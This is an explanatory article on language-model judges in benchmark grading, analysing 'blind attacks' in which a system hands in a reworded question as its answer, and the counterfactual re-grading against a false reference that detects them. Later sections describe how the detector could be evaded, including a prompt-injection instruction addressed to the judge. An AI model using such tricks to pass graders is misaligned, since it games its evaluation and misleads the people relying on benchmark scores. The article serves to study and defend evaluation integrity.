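# Using language-model judges to detect reworded questions in the grading of answers

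## How answers are graded by a model, and where rewording comes in

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, each stored with a reference answer. The answering system is the model under test, or a larger program that contains it. It submits a candidate answer to each question, and a grader compares that answer with the reference answer. The system's score is the share of its answers that pass. The grader used to be a few lines of code, but in much current work it is a second language model, called the judge.

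Rewording can make a grade wrong in two ways. A system can submit a slightly reworded version of the question as its answer, and the judge may mark it correct. Or somebody can reword the question before the system receives it, and the system may then err or give a good answer to a question that isn't in the benchmark. These problems are easy to confuse because both involve a paraphrased benchmark question, but the judge makes the mistake in the first case and the system being graded makes it in the second. Researchers use judge models to detect both.

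### What the judge receives

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example simple enough to follow step by step.

| Role | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in which city?" |
| Reference answer | "Salt Lake City" |
| Correct candidate answer | "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City." |
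| Wrong candidate answer | "Denver" |
| Restated question | "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" |

The judge is given the question, the reference answer and one candidate answer, and returns a verdict, such as True or False. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, write this as V = J(P), with P = {x, a, r}, where V is the verdict, J the judge, P the prompt, x the question, a the candidate answer and r the reference answer. Because the prompt includes r, the judge only has to decide whether a and r give the same answer to x. The prompt must also include the question, because whether two answers match depends on what was asked. "2002" and "February 2002" are equally good answers if the question asks for a year, but not if it asks for a month and year.

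A judge can also work without a reference. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, treat the reference as optional and note that reference-free evaluation suffers in domains where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compares a judge that sees the reference and a tolerance rule, an intermediate one that sees retrieved passages but no reference, and one that sees only the question and the candidate answer. Detection by counterfactual evaluation requires a reference, because it grades the same answer a second time against a deliberately falsified version of that reference.

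Some judges choose among more than two verdicts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions whose answers a judge grades as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". One example asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names him and adds the minutes of his goals is correct. An answer that names him but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because it contradicts the reference. "I don't know" is graded as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) still uses this scheme, giving its judge the same three inputs and asking for one of the letters A, B or C.

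### Why benchmarks do not simply match strings

The older method is exact match. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) defines an answer as correct under this method if and only if it appears in the benchmark's list of reference answers, ignoring differences in case, punctuation and articles. If the only reference answer is "Salt Lake City", exact match rejects "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City", even though it is correct.

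A less strict variant, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It balances the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference against the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. On the Olympics example, the correct sentence scores 0.50 because three of its nine words (without the article) match. The wrong answer, "Denver", scores 0, and the restated question scores 0.18 because it contains the word "city". Token F1 therefore lowers the score of a correct answer for being a full sentence, and it scores a non-answer slightly higher than a wrong answer.

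These failures are large enough to change conclusions. Kamalloo and colleagues had people check twelve systems' answers to 301 questions from a standard benchmark. Without worked examples in its prompt, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. With worked examples, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgment, which put it ahead of the system that had led under exact match. More than half of the mismatches came from answers that meant the same as the reference but, for example, included an explanation around the right date or used a different form of a person's name.

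That study is three years old, but string matching still misgrades newer models. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 models on 15 tasks and told each to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. Llama-3 70B broke the format in over 60% of its open-form mathematics answers. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly when extracting answers from a passage, but string-based scoring still put its accuracy 28.7 percentage points too low, largely because its answers were wordy. A judge handles these cases better. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, found that the best judge they tried tracked human grades far more closely than exact match did.

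Long answers also cause some trouble for judges. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) kept model grading but rewrote the judge's instructions after repeated gradings of some answers disagreed. For numbers, it replaced a general rule about significant figures with an explicit range. The longitude of Lilongwe, for example, is 33.7738, and any answer between 33.7586 and 33.8022 is accepted.

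*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that string matching often rejects answers that people accept but rarely accepts answers that people reject. This suggests running exact match first and calling the judge only when exact match fails, as *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) does for its search questions. This saves money but doesn't protect against a restated question submitted as an answer, which always fails exact match and so always reaches the judge.

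### The question handed in as an answer

Suppose a system submits "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" as its candidate answer. The text names no city, and exact match would reject it. A judge may accept it, because benchmarks use judges for their tolerance of different wording, and the text is very close in meaning to the question in the prompt, though not to the reference answer.

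The judge's instructions can make this worse. Liu and colleagues tell the judge to output 1 if the input "aligns with the question", and 0 if it states an answer that differs from the reference. A restated question aligns with the question about as well as any text could and states no answer, so a literal reading of the instructions favours a 1. Under the SimpleQA definitions, the same text would be "not attempted", since it neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. Whether a judge accepts a restated question therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording, not only on the judge's capability.

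The submitter doesn't need to know the answer. Liu and colleagues restated questions by having a model make exactly one minor change to the phrasing or word order of the original. They class the result as a blind attack, a submission that gets the same verdict whatever the reference answer is. If the judge accepts the restated question when the reference is "Salt Lake City", it should also accept it when the reference is "Penguin".

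### The question reworded before anyone answers it

The sentence "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" does not answer the original question, but it can replace that question as the answering system's input. Both wordings have the same meaning, so the reference answer is still Salt Lake City. If the system answers "Salt Lake City" to the original wording and "Denver" to the new one, the rewording has caused the system to make a mistake, and the judge is right to mark "Denver" wrong.

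Changing one digit gives "The 2006 Winter Olympics were held in which city?", and the right answer becomes Turin. If the benchmark keeps its old reference, a well-informed system answers "Turin" and gets no credit, and the judge has again followed its instructions. Here the system answered correctly, and the grade is misleading because the reference belongs to another question.

So a restated question misleads the judge, while a reworded input misleads the answering system, either into a mistake or into answering something else.

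Edits that change the answer can be very small. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model had to find a minimal edit to a question that would change its own answer. For a question about the number of works in an illustrators' society's first annual exhibition, the model proposed replacing "first" with "second". Such edits are legitimate in an experiment if the reference answer changes too. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), some edits to logic problems preserve the correct answer and others alter it, and the experimenters store a new reference answer when it is altered. A system that has merely memorised the benchmark should do worse on the altered problems.

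It is harder to say exactly when an edit keeps the meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, require a paraphrase to ask for exactly the same information as the original. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a working test: the two versions are equivalent insofar as the expected reference answer does not change. These usually agree, but not always. Replace "Olympics" with "Paralympics" in the example and the answer is still Salt Lake City, since the city hosted both, yet the question asks about a different event. A test that looked only at the reference would let this edit through. (*Brittlebench* adds, when it validates its edits, that they must not remove or alter information necessary to answer.)

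Faghih and colleagues warn about "meaning drift", where a paraphrase changes the meaning of the original question. If nobody notices the drift, the experimenter blames the answering system for an inconsistency that the paraphrase caused. To catch this, a judge receives the original and reworded questions, without a candidate answer, and decides whether they ask for the same information. Faghih and colleagues discard any paraphrase that fails this check, and also use a separate, smaller model to test whether each version entails the other. *perturber* (2026) also has a judge rate each pair for equivalence, and uses a judge that is not one of the models whose answers it scores.

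Faghih and colleagues also remove paraphrases that are too close to the original. They keep a paraphrase only if fewer than 80% of the words in the shorter text also appear in the other. The Olympics paraphrase would be removed because it contains the same nine words in another order. "Which city hosted the Winter Olympics of 2002?" would be kept, with an overlap of 75%. The paraphrases used to test answering systems can therefore differ more from the original than the near-copies that Liu and colleagues give the judge.

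Both kinds of detection rely on much the same skill, recognising that two sentences ask the same thing. If they do, the judge should reject the second sentence when it is a candidate answer and approve it when it is a reworded input. A judge can do either task, but only if its instructions make clear which one it faces.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

Suppose a test contains 100 correct answers, 100 wrong answers and 100 restated questions, and a judge labels each submission as correct, wrong or an attack. The counts below are invented for illustration.

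| Submission | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "wrong" | Verdict "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 94 | 2 |
| Attack (restated question) | 18 | 10 | 72 |

Precision and recall apply to one verdict at a time. The judge said "attack" 80 times and was right 72 times, so its precision on attacks is 72/80, or 0.90. The test contained 100 attacks and the judge found 72, so its recall on attacks is 0.72. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

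F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / 1.62 = 0.80.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a high value for one does little to offset a low value for the other. A judge that called all 300 submissions attacks would have a recall of 1 but a precision of one third, giving an F1 of only 0.50. For the verdict "correct", the precision is 88/110, or 0.80, the recall is 0.88 and the F1 is about 0.84. The 18 restated questions that the judge marked correct account for most of the lost precision.

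(The name F1 is overworked. Token F1 measures the overlap between an answer and its reference. SimpleQA reports an F-score that combines the share of all questions a system answers correctly with the share it gets right among those it attempts. Both grade the answering system, whereas the F1 in this table grades the judge.)

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge marks correct, here 18%. This is lower than the share of attacks the judge fails to identify, because it marked ten restated questions "wrong", which denied them credit without identifying them as attacks. The attack success rate is the relevant measure for someone who cares only about the benchmark score, while recall is more useful for finding out which participants are cheating. A judge with only two verdicts, correct and wrong, still has an attack success rate. To calculate precision and recall for such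 a judge, Liu and colleagues group wrong answers and attacks into a single class of submissions that should fail.

A false alarm is an honest answer that the judge flags as an attack. The table shows eight among 200 honest answers, a rate of 4%. Six were correct, so the answering system lost credit it had earned. The other two were wrong and would have scored nothing anyway, but in a competition that disqualifies cheats, flagging them would still mean accusing an honest entrant.

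## The formal argument for grading twice, once against a false answer

An honest answer passes because it matches the reference, so it should fail when the reference is replaced with a false answer. A response that only restates the question can pass under any reference, and Liu and colleagues use this difference to detect attacks.

### The decision rule

The judge first grades the candidate answer against the true reference, which is the standard evaluation. For the counterfactual evaluation, Liu and colleagues have a model invent a reference that "has nothing to do with" the true one, and the judge grades the same answer against it. For example, for a question about the singer Nana Mouskouri's backing group, "Penguin" or "Apple" replaces "The Athenians".

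| Standard evaluation | Counterfactual evaluation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Correct answer |
| 1 | 1 | Attack |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | Wrong answer |

A benchmark can skip the counterfactual evaluation for answers that score 0 on the standard evaluation, because that score already determines the result. If the judge accepts 60 of 100 answers, the procedure takes 160 gradings.

It also follows that the counterfactual evaluation can take credit away but never give it, so it cannot correct wrongful rejections. This limitation matters because judges that work only from references tend to be too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted 5 wrongly accepted answers and 66 wrongly rejected ones among 624, mostly where the list of reference answers was incomplete.

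The two prompts differ in more than the reference. The counterfactual prompt describes the false answer as "absolutely and unquestionably" right. It also keeps the instruction to output 1 if the submission aligns with the question, but adds "even if rephrased or paraphrased". A judge that follows this wording gives a restated question a 1, so the counterfactual evaluation is partly a paraphrase detector, and a high detection rate doesn't by itself confirm the argument about references. To test that argument alone, an experimenter would keep one prompt and change only the reference.

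### What counts as a blind attack

Liu and colleagues define a blind attack as a strategy φ that turns a question q into a candidate answer â = φ(q) such that, for every question,

EvalLLM(q, â, a) ⊥ a | q, â

Here EvalLLM is the judge's verdict, a is the true answer, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Someone who knows the question and the submission can't predict the verdict any better by learning the true answer.

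This is trivial if read as an ordinary statement about probabilities. The question about the 2002 Winter Olympics has one true answer, so a is fixed once the question is given, and every verdict is independent of a fixed value. Every response would then count as a blind attack, including "Salt Lake City".

The formula has content only if it describes an intervention. Hold the question and the submission fixed, replace the reference by hand, and see whether the verdict changes. If V(r) is the verdict when the prompt contains reference r, the condition becomes

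P(V(r) = 1) = P(V(r′) = 1) for all references r and r′.

Liu and colleagues use this form when they justify the method, and the counterfactual evaluation carries out the intervention.

Researchers in causal inference have studied the gap between these two readings. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a variable if changing that variable, with all else fixed, leaves the prediction unchanged. They show that invariance implies certain independences in the data, but that these independences don't guarantee invariance. One reason is that the data may lack some values of the variable. A benchmark is an extreme case, since it pairs each question with a single true answer. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove the stronger result that no set of independences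 puts any bound on how often an outcome would stay the same after the change. Both papers deal with data in which nobody can observe the counterfactual, but a benchmark's operator can observe it by entering another reference and running the judge again.

Even then, "the verdict doesn't change" could mean that the probability of each verdict stays the same or that every individual verdict does. Fawkes and Evans give an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether an outcome copies a binary variable or reverses it. The outcome is 1 half the time whatever the variable's value, yet changing the variable flips the outcome in every case.

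This matters for judges because their verdicts can be random. Liu and colleagues ran theirs at a temperature of 0.7, at which the same prompt can produce different outputs. Suppose the verdict on some submission is a fair coin toss under every reference. The submission meets the definition of a blind attack, but in a quarter of cases the two gradings are 1 and then 0, which the rule counts as a correct answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper check would need repeated gradings over many references and a statistical test. Their shortcut assumes that the attacker wants a 1 and that a good attack gets one nearly every time.

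The definition also covers submissions that are not attacks. A blank answer gets a 0 against every reference, so its verdict is also invariant and the rule marks it wrong, as it should.

Like a blind attacker, an honest system in a closed-book test works from the question alone. If it wrongly guesses "Denver", the guess is not an attack, because the verdict would change to 1 if the reference were "Denver". The definition of an attack therefore has to depend on how the verdict changes with the reference, not on how the submitter arrived at the text.

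Whether a submission counts as a blind attack also depends on the judge and its prompt. With a judge that always outputs 1, the rule labels all of the same answers attacks, including "Salt Lake City". Real judges can behave like this on particular questions. A judge that learned in training where the Games took place may accept "Salt Lake City" even when the prompt gives "Penguin" as the correct answer, and the rule then labels an honest system's answer an attack.

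### How often the rule errs

Let s be the chance that the judge outputs 1 for a given submission under the true reference, and f the chance that it outputs 1 under a false one. If the two gradings are independent, the three decisions have these probabilities:

- correct answer: s(1 − f)
- attack: s × f
- wrong answer: 1 − s

The values of s and f below are invented for illustration.

| Submission | s | f | Rule says "correct" | Rule says "attack" | Rule says "wrong" |
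|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.98 | 0.05 | 93.1% | 4.9% | 2% |
| Wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.96% | 0.04% | 98% |
| Restated question | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.75% | 90.25% | 5% |

The attack success rate falls from 95% under the standard evaluation to 4.75%, but 4.9% of correct answers lose their credit. Wrong answers almost never trigger a false alarm, since the judge would have to accept them twice by mistake. If the judge accepts "Denver" once by mistake, though, the rule will almost certainly not correct the mistake, because "Denver" doesn't match "Penguin" either.

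This rule works less well against weaker attacks. If the judge accepts a submission with the same probability p under every reference, the submission earns credit with probability p(1 − p). This is 4.75% for p = 0.95 but 25% for p = 0.5, which is the maximum. An attacker would therefore do better with a text that fools the judge half the time than with one that nearly always works. But the attacker would also be flagged on about a quarter of the questions, which would be hard to miss over a whole benchmark.

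These formulas hold for one submission at a time, so putting averages into them can mislead. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of restated questions under either kind of reference. If each question has an independent 80% chance of being accepted each time, the rule flags 64% and credits 16%. If the judge instead always accepts the same 80% and always rejects the rest, the rule flags 80% and credits none, so repeated mistakes help in this case.

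### Several false answers

If a false answer happens to overlap in meaning or wording with the true one, the judge accepts an honest answer when grading it against the false one. Liu and colleagues propose generating several distinct false answers, grading against each, and taking a consensus. They leave testing this to future work and don't specify the number of false answers or the voting rule.

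Take three false answers and a majority vote. The chance that at least two of the three gradings give a 1 is

f₃ = 3f²(1 − f) + f³.

This is about 0.007 for honest answers with f = 0.05 and about 0.993 for attacks with f = 0.95. With the values of s from the table, false alarms on correct answers fall from 4.9% to about 0.7%, and the attack success rate falls from 4.75% to about 0.7%.

The argument follows the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies to panels of judges. If voters are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows when each voter is right more than half the time, and less reliable when each is right less than half the time. An attack with f = 0.4 gets a majority only 35% of the time, so voting makes it harder to detect. An invariant attack can succeed at most about 26% of the time against the three-answer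 vote, slightly more than against a single false answer.

A stricter rule would flag a submission if any of the three counterfactual gradings gave a 1. That cuts the attacker's best result to about 11% but raises false alarms on correct answers to 14%.

All of this assumes independent errors, which are unlikely when one judge grades the same answer three times. Only the false answer changes, while the question, the candidate answer, the instructions and the model stay the same. Voting removes errors caused by an unlucky false answer, because the next one will probably be better, but it doesn't remove errors caused by the rest of the prompt. For example, "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City" repeats most of the question's words, and a judge that takes it to align with the question will do so whether the false answer is "Penguin" or "Apple".

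Suppose the 5% error rate on honest answers has two sources. The judge accepts 2.5% of honest answers whichever false answer it grades them against, and it accepts each of the others about 2.6% of the time, independently in each grading. The errors in any two gradings of the same answer then have a correlation of about 0.49. Taking the majority of three gradings lowers the false acceptance rate to only 2.7%, compared with 0.7% if all the errors were independent.

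Kohli uses a standard formula to express such correlation as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ (here a number, unrelated to the attack strategy above),

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The three gradings in the example are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Kohli's own panel of nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

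Varying the prompt or the judge may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. On their main dataset, judges with different prompt styles shared errors as much as judges with the same style. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had an average error correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, though Hossain and colleagues caution that this effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Neither paper had judges grade against false references, so errors in that kind of grading could be less or more correlated. But a fall from 5% to 0.7% is best treated as the most that three false answers could achieve for honest submissions of this kind.

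### What gets past the rule

A system that doesn't know the host city could submit "Salt Lake City, Denver, Turin or Calgary". A lenient judge finds the reference in the list and outputs 1. When it grades the list against the false answer "Penguin", it finds no match and outputs 0, so the rule declares the answer correct. The list gets credit for four guesses at once, but it isn't a blind attack under the definition because its verdict depends on the reference.

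The instructions for the standard evaluation have to deal with answers that list several candidates. Haas and colleagues tell their judge to grade an answer as not attempted if it offers several candidates without committing to one, but to allow a hedged answer that does commit. The guidelines for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) allow extra information only if it is neither incorrect nor in conflict with the rest of the answer. Under either policy, the list fails before any counterfactual evaluation.

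An attacker who knows about the rule could also exploit the false reference. In direct prompt injection, the submission contains instructions to the judge, such as to output 1. Liu and colleagues found in early experiments that modern models resist this fairly well, so they turned to restated questions. But suppose a judge did follow an instruction to output 1 if the stated reference is a sensible reply to the question, and 0 otherwise. It would output 1 for "Salt Lake City" and 0 for "Penguin", so the submission would pass as correct. The same instruction would work with any true reference that the benchmark might plausibly contain, because the detector's false reference is absurd.

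### Choosing the false answer

Both problems suggest using a plausible false answer. Against "Denver", the judge that obeyed the order would output 1 again, and so would the judge that accepted the list. The rule would then flag both submissions. (It would miss a list that happened to leave Denver out.)

Other evidence supports using plausible false answers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced true references with either a random answer of the same type from the same dataset or a plausible wrong answer written by a model. Judges generally departed from the reference more often when it was a random answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that a random answer conflicts more sharply with what the judge knows, so the judge falls back on its own knowledge. A reference that gives "Penguin" as the host of the Winter Olympics conflicts with that knowledge even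 more sharply.

However, plausible false answers bring back the risk of overlap. If the true answer is "2002", then "February 2002" is a plausible and different answer, but a judge may well accept an honest "2002" against it. For a numerical question, the false number has to lie outside the range the grading instructions allow. Some questions have several right answers, and none of these can serve as the false reference. If the benchmark asks for any city that has hosted the Winter Olympics and the true reference is "Salt Lake City", the false reference can't be "Turin", which is also correct.

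Yes/no questions are the hardest case, and Liu and colleagues include a dataset of them, StrategyQA. If the true answer is "yes", the only natural false answer is "no", so there are no others to use in a vote. A word like "Penguin" doesn't answer a yes/no question.

A judge can also mistake a restated yes/no question for an assertion. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-turbo took "Can you marry your cousin in Australia" to suggest that such marriages are allowed, although the reference answer was "No". If a judge reads a restatement this way when the true answer is "yes", it accepts the restatement against "yes" and rejects it against "no", so the rule credits the restatement as a correct answer.

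### Other tests that swap one input

Researchers often change one input to a model and check whether the output changes. How they interpret the result depends on whether the output should change. Veitch and colleagues discuss tests that change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", which a model passes if its predicted sentiment stays the same. A judge's verdict on an honest answer should depend on the reference, so a verdict that stays at 1 when the reference changes is a warning.

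Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran this second sort of test on reward models, which score solutions without a reference. They kept each mathematical solution fixed and either removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or changed its numbers. Removing the question altered the scores least, and changing the numbers altered them most on some datasets. In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem, and average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. The models reacted strongly to a question that contradicted the solution, but someone who had only removed the question might have concluded that they ignore it. A judge's response to "Penguin" may likewise be a poor guide to its response to "Denver".

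The swapped-reference test by Lee and colleagues is the method most similar to counterfactual evaluation. Each question has an original reference and a swapped one, with a candidate answer to match each, and the judge grades all four combinations. It should accept the two matching pairs and reject the two mismatched ones. If it accepts the original answer against the swapped reference, Lee and colleagues count an error by the judge. Liu and colleagues would attribute the same pair of verdicts, 1 and then 1, to a fault in the submission.

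If the judge gives a 1 both times, the operator of the benchmark can't tell from the grades alone which one is right. The operator also needs to know how often this judge accepts honest, correct answers against false references, which is the f for correct answers in the derivation above. Lee and colleagues measure this rate directly by pairing original answers with swapped references. Their judges did especially badly with answers that matched the swapped reference, rejecting answers they should have accepted. Counterfactual evaluation doesn't normally involve that pairing, so a judge's overall accuracy under swapped references can make it look less suitable for detecting attacks than it is.

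## Experiments with restated questions handed in as answers

Liu and colleagues tested how often judges accept restated questions as answers, and how often the counterfactual evaluation catches them, on 600 questions, 100 picked at random from each of six English datasets. GSM8K contains mathematical word problems, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that leave the necessary reasoning steps unstated, and TruthfulQA covers subjects people often hold false beliefs about.

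GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote three submissions for each question: a correct answer, a wrong answer and a restatement of the question. For the correct answer, it either put the exact reference answer into a full sentence (HotpotQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA) or reworded it slightly (the other three datasets). The wrong answer was plausible and came from the same general context, but was not a synonym or variant spelling of the reference. Each judge graded 1,800 submissions at a temperature of 0.7.

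Four of the seven judges were OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o1. The other three were smaller models that anyone can download: Mistral-7B, Google's Gemma-12B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Gemma-12B belongs to the Gemma 3 family of 2025, and the others date from 2024 or earlier, so none is a current frontier model. A limited search found no replication with either the same judges or newer ones.

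### Acceptance under the standard evaluation

The table gives the number of submissions, out of 600 of each kind, that each judge marked correct when it saw the true reference.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Restated questions accepted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 591 | 5 | 599 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 586 | 4 | 589 | 98.2% |
| GPT-4o | 587 | 7 | 575 | 95.8% |
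| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 536 | 502 | 523 | 87.2% |
| Gemma-12B | 585 | 13 | 481 | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 534 | 63 | 466 | 77.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 541 | 17 | 371 | 61.8% |

Five of the judges accepted most of the restated questions but fewer than 3% of the wrong answers, so they were not simply lenient. The judge o1 accepted a larger share of the restated questions than of the correct answers. Someone who knew none of the answers could have got full marks from o1 on all but one question by rewording the questions.

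LLaMA-3.1-8B, by contrast, accepted 84% of the wrong answers, so restating the question gained an attacker almost nothing over guessing. Its attack success rate mostly reflects its tendency to accept nearly any answer.

The overall accuracy that Liu and colleagues report for this stage is easy to misread. It is 75.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo and only 65.9% for o1, because a third of the submissions were attacks and o1 fell for more of them. On the 1,200 honest submissions alone, o1 was right 98.8% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo 93.7%. Someone who chose a judge by its accuracy on honest answers would choose o1, and would learn nothing about this weakness. (Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o surpassed o1 in the absence of attacks, but their counts give o1 slightly fewer errors, 14 against 18 and 20.)

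The honest submissions were also easier to grade than many real ones. In three datasets, the correct answer contained the reference word for word. The printed example of a wrong answer is the single word "Denver", while the correct answer is a full sentence. If that difference was common, a judge could have used the form of a submission as a clue. Real systems give answers that hedge, add details or are only partly right, so these figures probably overstate how well the judges grade honest work.

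The weaker judges' results varied considerably between datasets. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 84 of the 100 restated questions from TriviaQA but only 22 from TruthfulQA, where it was stricter in general and rejected 23 correct answers. Mistral-7B could hardly grade GSM8K, accepting 46 correct answers, 37 wrong ones and 37 restated questions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 accepted at least 93 of the 100 restated questions on every dataset.

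### After the counterfactual evaluation

The next table shows the final decisions after the counterfactual evaluation is added. The "rejected" column counts the restated questions that were ultimately marked wrong, nearly always because they had already failed the standard evaluation.

| Judge | Restated questions still credited | Restated questions flagged | Restated questions rejected | Correct answers flagged |
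|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1 | 598 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 588 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 571 | 27 | 19 |
| Gemma-12B | 15 | 466 | 119 | 28 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 33 | 451 | 116 | 375 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 127 | 243 | 230 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 265 | 201 | 134 | 80 |

With o1, the attack success rate dropped from 99.8% to 0.2%, and no correct answer lost credit. With GPT-4o, it dropped from 95.8% to 0.3%, but 19 correct answers lost credit. Drops this large would be unlikely to disappear with a different random sample of questions. By a standard rule of thumb, however, o1's zero false alarms in 600 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. At that rate, a benchmark with 10,000 correct answers would still produce about 50 false alarms.

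Gemma-12B was the only small judge that rejected restated questions nearly as well as the OpenAI models. Mistral-7B still credited 44% of the restated questions and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct answers, so a benchmark that relied on it would get little protection from the second grading. LLaMA-3.1-8B let through only 33 restated questions, but it also flagged 375 correct answers. It credited more wrong answers (158) than correct ones (121).

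The second grading caught almost no honest errors, as the decision rule would suggest. The 13 wrong answers that Gemma-12B had accepted under the standard evaluation all kept their credit, as did the five accepted by o1 and the four accepted by GPT-4o-mini.

Only the smaller judges had the expected difficulty with yes/no questions. On StrategyQA, Mistral-7B still credited 71 of the 87 restated questions it had first accepted, and 15 of Gemma-12B's 28 false alarms came from this dataset. GPT-4o wrongly flagged one correct answer there and credited one restated question, while o1 made neither kind of mistake.

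The published counts contain small inconsistencies. For Mistral-7B, the pooled row for attacks adds up to 610 instead of 600 because it lists 211 flagged submissions, while the counts for the separate datasets add up to 201. The table above uses 201, which also equals the 466 restatements accepted in the standard evaluation minus the 265 that kept their credit. The printed precision and F1 for this judge match neither count and would require 210. The difference is too small to change the verdict on Mistral-7B.

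A second oddity is that LLaMA-3.1-8B rejects 116 restatements in the counterfactual evaluation, up from 77, although the evaluation shouldn't change the number of rejections. Liu and colleagues report that this judge sometimes returned no usable verdict and that they counted these cases as incorrect, which probably explains the rise. GPT-4o's count changes by only two.

### Why the attack F1 understates the protection

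Liu and colleagues summarise detection with an F1 score for the verdict "attack", which is only 0.564 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The judge's precision is high, at 0.927, since 243 of the 262 submissions it flagged were attacks. The F1 is low because the judge caught only 40.5% of the 600 attacks.

The judge had already marked 230 of the unflagged attacks as wrong answers, but recall counts them as misses, just like the 127 that got through. Together, the two gradings denied credit to 473 of the 600 restated questions, or 79%. For Gemma-12B, the F1 is 0.852, while 97.5% of attacks were denied credit.

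Two very different judges can also have similar F1 scores. LLaMA-3.1-8B has an attack F1 of 0.524, close to that of GPT-3.5-turbo, but it flags 62% of all submissions, including most of the correct answers. GPT-3.5-turbo flags too few submissions, though it is nearly always right when it flags one. An organiser choosing between them would need to know at least the share of attacks that still earn credit and the share of correct answers that lose it.

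The counterfactual evaluation can be assessed on its own by looking only at the attacks that reached it, which are the restated questions that a judge had at first accepted. GPT-4o flagged nearly all of these, Gemma-12B 97%, GPT-3.5-turbo 66% and Mistral-7B 43%. By this measure, GPT-3.5-turbo is a mediocre detector, though better than its F1 suggests.

### The wording of the two prompts

These results have at least two possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. One is the argument about references, and the other is that the judges mostly followed their instructions. The interpretation below is based on the printed prompts, and Liu and colleagues did not test it.

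In the standard prompt, the rule for giving a 1 (that the submission "aligns with the question") doesn't mention the reference. This works for honest submissions, because the rule for giving a 0 catches wrong answers, but it lets a restated question through.

The counterfactual prompt asks for a 1 in that case explicitly. A judge that obeyed both prompts to the letter would produce these verdicts:

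| Submission | Standard evaluation | Counterfactual evaluation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | Correct answer |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | Wrong answer |
| Restated question | 1 | 1 | Attack |

o1's final decisions departed from this pattern on 16 of the 1,800 submissions. Its near-total acceptance of restated questions under the standard evaluation may therefore reflect this instruction more than a general tendency of judges. A judge told to output 1 only if the submission gives the same answer as the reference might have rejected most restated questions, leaving few for the counterfactual evaluation to detect.

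The results for the OpenAI judges favour this reading. The three later models accepted far more restated questions than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Better models should follow a badly drafted rule more faithfully, but one would expect them to confuse a question with an answer less often. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo's limited grasp of language made it less susceptible to subtle changes of meaning.

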